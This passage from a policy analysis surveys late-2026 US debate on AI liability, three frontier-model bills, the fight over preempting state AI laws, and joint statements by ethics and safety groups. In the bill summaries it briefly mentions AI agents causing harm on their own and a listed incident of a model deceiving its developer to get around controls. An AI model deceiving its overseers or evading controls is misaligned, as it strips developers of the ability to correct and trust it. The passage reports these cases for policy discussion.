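| RISE Act | No help with proof | Fewer claims when a professional's use of AI causes the harm |

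Organisations' positions on these proposals are again hard to sort by community. The Future of Life Institute wanted the European directive to go further, with strict liability for general-purpose AI and a reversed burden of proof for other systems. That would have helped in both cases. CDT's European office and other rights groups objected when the Commission dropped the directive. In the United States, the Center for Humane Technology, which began by campaigning against addictive social media, had already proposed in 2024 that AI be treated as a product.

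Safety researchers did not all reject a safe harbour. Kokotajlo wrote that his group had advised Lummis's office and tentatively endorsed the RISE Act because it might make companies reveal how they want their models to behave. His reservations were that a company could keep its secrets by accepting liability, and that it would have 30 days after a release to publish its documents.

Gebru's criticism of executives who seek to escape liability suggests that she would dislike trading a liability shield for information, and the April 2023 brief opposed a similar bargain in Europe, the Council's disclaimer clause. This dispute would be substantive because a person who mainly wants information might accept the shield to get it, but an injured patient would then have the information and no legal claim.

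### Liability for agents

The breaches of 2026 added a case in which nobody told the AI system to do harm, which older law handles badly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but legal experts doubt that American law covers agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects fights over who will pay.

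Two proposals would fill this gap. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

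OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules accepts liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this is a single principle, which someone would still have to turn into a workable standard. Almost anyone can support "liability for severe harms" before the drafters decide what counts as severe, what a victim must prove and whether the company must be able to pay.

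### Three federal bills on frontier models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

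| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The company needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
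| Who can stop a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

When test results are unclear, MONITOR keeps the model off the market until someone approves it, while FRONTIER lets the company go ahead unless the government steps in. This is the most important difference between the two, and it resembles the choice between MIRI's and CDT's rules on open weights.

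FRONTIER has changed a lot in six months. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Under that draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a private verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft also shielded the verifiers from liability. This would have removed one reason for them to be careful.

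Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. The bill's list of critical incidents included stolen weights, loss of control and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not discrimination (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

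SAFE goes furthest. The outline its sponsors published on 19 November includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

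It also has the most ambitious liability rule of the three, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a clear claim. The victims of the $2 billion attack might not, because a criminal who asks a model to break into a power company intends the result, and the courts would have to decide whose intentions count. If the developer can't pay, the rule alone won't deter it enough, so the tests before release would still matter.

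These bills do little for the rejected applicants unless the program that ranked them runs on a frontier model and a regulator chooses to examine its effects on hiring. A state could still pass its own law to help them.

SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold before then. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but officials who used them early would have to do so without the evaluators in place.

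### How groups have responded so far

SAFE's text and MONITOR are only days old, so most reactions concern earlier versions. A safety group complained in June that the Great American AI Act did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* had been more enthusiastic, calling it the best AI bill that Congress hadn't introduced.

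The July version was milder. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. This would have suited people concerned mainly about software used in hiring better than people who wanted California to go further on catastrophic risk.

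Some supporters of FRONTIER doubt that governments can write good technical rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, told Capitol Releases that freezing "the perfect rules" in place would not work and that a competitive market of verifiers would. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner supports this view with a better argument, that the necessary tests don't exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. But verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, as auditors have elsewhere. SAFE's government evaluators come closer to the independence that Heidy Khlaaf asked for, if they don't become too friendly with the companies where they are stationed.

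A letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published on 16 September is the best guide to what a wider group wants. Safety organisations signed it together with consumer and public-interest groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. SAFE comes closest to this list. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the last demand but has no binding federal standards.

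The signatories described catastrophic risk at length and did not mention discrimination. The leading ethics research institutes did not sign, and they don't seem to have taken prominent positions on the three bills. They have no obvious reason to oppose SAFE's tests or its liability rule, since they have long asked for developers to be held responsible for their products. They are more likely to object to the time Congress spends on a frontier bill while the hiring case remains unresolved.

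Anthropic has been less helpful to its allies. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. This lobbying is the kind of evidence that would support Gebru's charge of regulatory capture. It doesn't support the idea that safety advocates as a whole work for the companies, because many of them attacked the draft.

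### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

The oldest objection to licensing is that big companies support it. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That same year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and that nobody could enforce it for long, because training a given model keeps getting cheaper.

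The arithmetic supports their argument. If approval costs $20 million per model, a licence takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from a start-up that earns $100 million. The largest companies also have staff to sit on the committees that write the standards, and a slow approval hurts a new company with one product more than an established one with ten.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. This works if a licence covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, since small companies can't afford to build them. It works less well once cheaper models become dangerous. A company with $50 million in assets could expect to pay at most $500,000 for the attack in the example, a tenth of what the larger developer would, so liability deters it even less. A regulator worried about catastrophe therefore has to license models by what they can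 do, which imposes costs on small companies too. The government could pay for their tests, which would cost far less than a $2 billion attack.

A better reply is that the United States already has something like licensing, without the safeguards. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for officials to allow a wider release. The Center for American Progress regards this as government approval in practice. No statute sets the criteria, and small companies lack direct access to the White House. A licensing law with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would treat newcomers more fairly, but it would also make the practice harder to end.

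Neither reply does much to reassure people who publish model weights. Suspending a licence can't recall published weights, so a regulator would want stronger evidence before approving an open model. Companies that keep their weights secret would therefore gain an advantage even if every applicant paid the same fee.

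## Statements and campaigns that members of both communities joined

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Ethics and safety organisations both campaigned against that ban. All three frontier bills before Congress in late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Since the campaign, ethics and safety organisations have signed other statements together, but some are much vaguer and so are weaker evidence of agreement.

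### The ban on state AI laws

The proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have blocked laws that each community wanted, including rules against discrimination by hiring software and the bills on frontier models that later became SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (NCLC, 2025), about 140 organisations asked House leaders on 19 May 2025 to drop the ban. The signatories included DAIR, Data & Society, CDT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as well as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for rules on frontier models. Most of the others were unions, consumer groups, civil rights groups and arts organisations.

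The letter is mostly about discrimination, deepfakes, biased health decisions and chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. One sentence adds cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The signatories wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

Many opponents of the moratorium also explained their reasons separately. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected 20 of their statements in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute published their own reasons.

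| Who | Reason for opposing the ban |
|---|---|
| Data & Society | States could no longer prevent discrimination in government programmes or regulate landlords who set rents by algorithm |
| CDT | People with disabilities face particular risks when AI helps decide who gets jobs, schooling or health care |
| AI Now | AI is already harming children and workers, and social media shows how hard it is to regulate an industry late |
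| Encode | Deepfake pornography and scams against older people |
| Future of Life Institute | State laws protect families, jobs and communities |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI is changing too fast to go ten years without state or national rules |
| Institute for Family Studies | States have laws against AI-made pornography, including images of children |
| Heritage Foundation | States have a constitutional role, and no federal safeguards would replace their laws |

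These reasons don't follow the usual split between the ethics and safety communities. Encode and the Future of Life Institute both stressed everyday harms, and neither mentioned extinction. In the table, only Amodei, who runs an AI company, argued mainly from the speed of AI progress. The safety groups may have chosen reasons they thought would persuade senators, so the shared demand is better evidence of agreement than the similar reasons.

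AI Now and the Future of Life Institute both opposed the ban but did not sign the May letter, so its signatures are not a complete list of the ban's opponents.

Other groups wrote their own letters. Encode and Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns for children's safety online, helped lead one from 77 organisations. More than 50 civil rights organisations sent another, which warned about algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Separate letters let each group put its own concern first, which they could not all do in a single letter with 140 signatories.

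Senate Republicans then revised the ban so that states would have to accept it to receive certain federal broadband money. More than 140 groups called this "budgetary blackmail" in a June letter, quoted in Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that the Senate removed the ban on 1 July. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain.

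### What happened after the vote

Supporters of the ban tried again that November by attaching it to a defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left it out. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" would also lose some broadband money, under a condition much like the one the Senate had dropped.

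EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC and the Future of Life Institute both attacked. In June, the draft Great American AI Act proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call. Demand Progress organised another letter against it. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected.

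By late November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws. But ethics groups had lost ground in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was one of the strongest state laws against discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, but preserving a state's power to regulate AI evidently doesn't ensure that the state will use it.

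Opposing a ban is also easier than agreeing on what should replace it. The revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving "more protective" ones in force. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. Suppose the federal law required an outside audit every two years for both weapons risks and discrimination, while California required one every year for weapons risks alone. A safety researcher might call California's law more protective, and an ethics researcher might disagree. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring companies to obey both laws wherever possible.

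### A prohibition with two readings

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". This is a much more drastic demand than those in the preemption letters. More than 65,000 people had signed the statement within the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

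The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement doesn't specify how to recognise a system about to reach that point, who would judge the scientific consensus, or how governments would measure public support. Those details would determine which experiments a company had to stop.

Two signatories describe the demand differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Max Tegmark saying that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. In the same press release, Stuart Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Under Russell's reading, a company with strong evidence that its system was safe might be allowed to continue even if most of the public objected. The statement's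 text wouldn't allow this, because it also requires public support.

Signatories also differed about what was wrong with superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio cited misalignment and malicious use. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared that pursuing it could undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. A ban on superintelligence would do little about his complaint, since companies can already build addictive chatbots with much weaker models.

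The press release lists only a tiny fraction of the signatories, and none of those listed is from AI Now or DAIR. Commenting on the Sanders panel in 2026, Alex Hanna criticized Tegmark on the grounds that giving up superintelligence would leave the rest of the industry's power intact. Her criticism also applies to this statement, but it would be a guess to call it DAIR's reason for not signing.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

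The Declaration of March 2026 has a broader range of signatories. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that its supporters wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded AI Now. So did Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, evangelical leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. The announcement doesn't list AI Now, DAIR, Timnit Gebru or Emily Bender, but it names only a small share of the signatories, who now include more than 900 people and 313 organisations.

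*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 clauses in five parts and doesn't identify who proposed each one. The table groups the main clauses by who had previously pushed for similar ideas, though some of these placements are matters of judgment.

| Part | Closest to AI safety | Closest to AI ethics | Closest to labour, religious or child-safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Off-switches; no superintelligence race; no systems that copy or improve themselves | Honesty about what a system can do | – |
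| Avoiding concentration of power | No irreversible loss of humanity's options | No monopolies; no exemption from oversight | Shared prosperity; a democratic say over changes to work |
| Protecting the human experience | – | Labels on AI content; chatbots that admit they are AI | Family and faith communities; no exploiting children; tests for suicidal thoughts; no addictive design |
| Human agency and liberty | No AI that leaves people enfeebled | Rights over personal data; privacy of emotional states | Freedom of religious practice; no legal personhood for AI |
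| Responsibility of companies | Independent safety standards; criminal penalties for catastrophic harm | Developer and deployer liability; explanations after harm; no regulatory capture | Criminal penalties over banned products aimed at children |

Safety researchers got their most ambitious demand in the clause on superintelligence, which closely follows the October statement. Ethics researchers got liability, privacy and limits on corporate power, but none of the 33 clauses mentions discrimination, energy use or the pay of data workers. A rejected job applicant could still benefit from the clause calling for people to be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible, though a duty to test hiring software for bias would help more.

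The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the Declaration either, but this matters little to safety advocates because the Declaration includes the measures they want to prevent extinction. It doesn't include the tests for discrimination that some ethics researchers want.

The labour federation AFL-CIO dealt with the gaps more openly than most supporters. Its Tech Institute endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and published a supplement that shows where its agreement ends. In it, the institute asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a role for workers in research. It also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable and urged people to recognise the technology's limitations, which is much closer to what ethics researchers say about AI than to what Bengio or Russell says.

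Mustafa Suleyman's signature is harder to interpret. He set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, yet signed a text that would prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met. He could believe, without contradiction, that his team is doing the research needed to meet them, while another signatory could think the team should close immediately.

The Declaration's website reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 80% wanted humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Each option combined several issues, so someone who wanted both fast progress and strict oversight had no good answer. The poll therefore supports the Declaration's broad direction better than it supports any of the 33 clauses.

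Some supporters have since joined the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded. It has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate their work on policy. Members include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a rights group that Marc Rotenberg founded. Organisations that draft policy together will have to settle questions that the Declaration leaves open, so their joint proposals should be better evidence of what they agree on.

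### An alliance against one company

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of warning others about the danger of AI that improves itself while racing to build it. It also says the company used "safety branding" to court investors, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

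The signatories include Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark, David Krueger and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Rumman Chowdhury and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed too. Émile Torres signed despite predicting that safety researchers will eventually join the accelerationists. Gebru, Bender and the leaders of AI Now did not sign, and neither did Bengio or Russell.

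Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The center's director, Hendrycks, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They could still sign the same text because the phrase "self-serving regulation" covers different objections. The center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, so it wants stricter rules than the company does. An accelerationist could agree that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving because he thinks the company wants rules that would burden its competitors. If Congress voted on a licensing bill, the center and the accelerationist would want opposite results.

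Even the safety advocates on the list stress different things. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt, thinks it is evil to build superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent. Elmore adds in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic does extra harm by persuading people that it can build superintelligence safely. Soares is less certain that building it is always wrong. He argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company trying to build superintelligence must do everything it can to change the circumstances that make it race.

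AI Now criticises Anthropic for almost the opposite reason. The institute reports that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said Anthropic's safety policies had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current products. She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer helped the company. Khlaaf and Soares both doubt Anthropic's claim to put safety first, but even if the company spent all its political influence on ending the race, as Soares might want, it would not have addressed Khlaaf's criticism.

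Some of the charges against Anthropic are well supported, including that it weakened its promise to pause and lobbied for a draft bill that critics found too weak. But three of its main rivals weakened similar promises, and Anthropic still came first in the AI Safety Index. The case for singling it out depends mostly on the gap between its reputation and its conduct.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement by name. In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a spokesperson gave a general reply to the company's safety critics, saying that it wants a "race to the top on safety" and to show that careful development can succeed commercially. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, because a company could sincerely believe that it must compete to improve the industry. It doesn't address the weakened pledge. Nolan also reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's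 headquarters on the day trading began, demanding a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. The statement, by contrast, asks for no law and commits its signatories only to an opinion of one company.

### Halting the construction of data centres

Proposals to stop building data centres ask for a specific action, but their supporters want it for different reasons. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and local groups, including Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium because of emissions, water use and rising electricity bills. Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, mainly so that democracy could catch up with AI and the technology could benefit more than the very rich. A moratorium appeals to people worried about superintelligence because training frontier models takes enormous computing power.

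These reasons imply different conditions for lifting the moratorium, as a few possible compromises make clear.

| Possible compromise | Nearby residents | Climate campaigners | People who want slower AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds in another state | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| The company adds its own clean power and uses little water | Mostly satisfied | Mostly satisfied | Not satisfied |
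| Governments limit the training of frontier models but let construction continue | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Mostly satisfied |

A moratorium might also slow AI less than its supporters hope. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for training and the rest to serve customers. If it couldn't build more data centres, it could still move 30,000 chips from customers to training and double the computing power of its largest project. The lost revenue might discourage this, but the moratorium wouldn't forbid it. A national moratorium could also send construction abroad. Neither problem matters much to people who want cheaper electricity.

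Safety advocates are divided about joining such campaigns. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht objects that popular causes such as data-centre moratoriums don't necessarily make good policy. He fears a movement that takes up everyone's complaints would end up dropping existential risk. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants safety advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards people worried about data centres or their children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety researchers have too little power to win without allies, and that Congress will act on AI whether or not they take part.

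Leicht is right about the danger, since a legislator could satisfy most of a data-centre coalition with cheaper electricity without restricting AI development. But safety advocates wouldn't remove that danger by refusing to join, because residents and environmental groups will negotiate over data centres anyway. Safety advocates who join would have to explicitly demand a limit on frontier training, and they might then learn how many of their allies want one.
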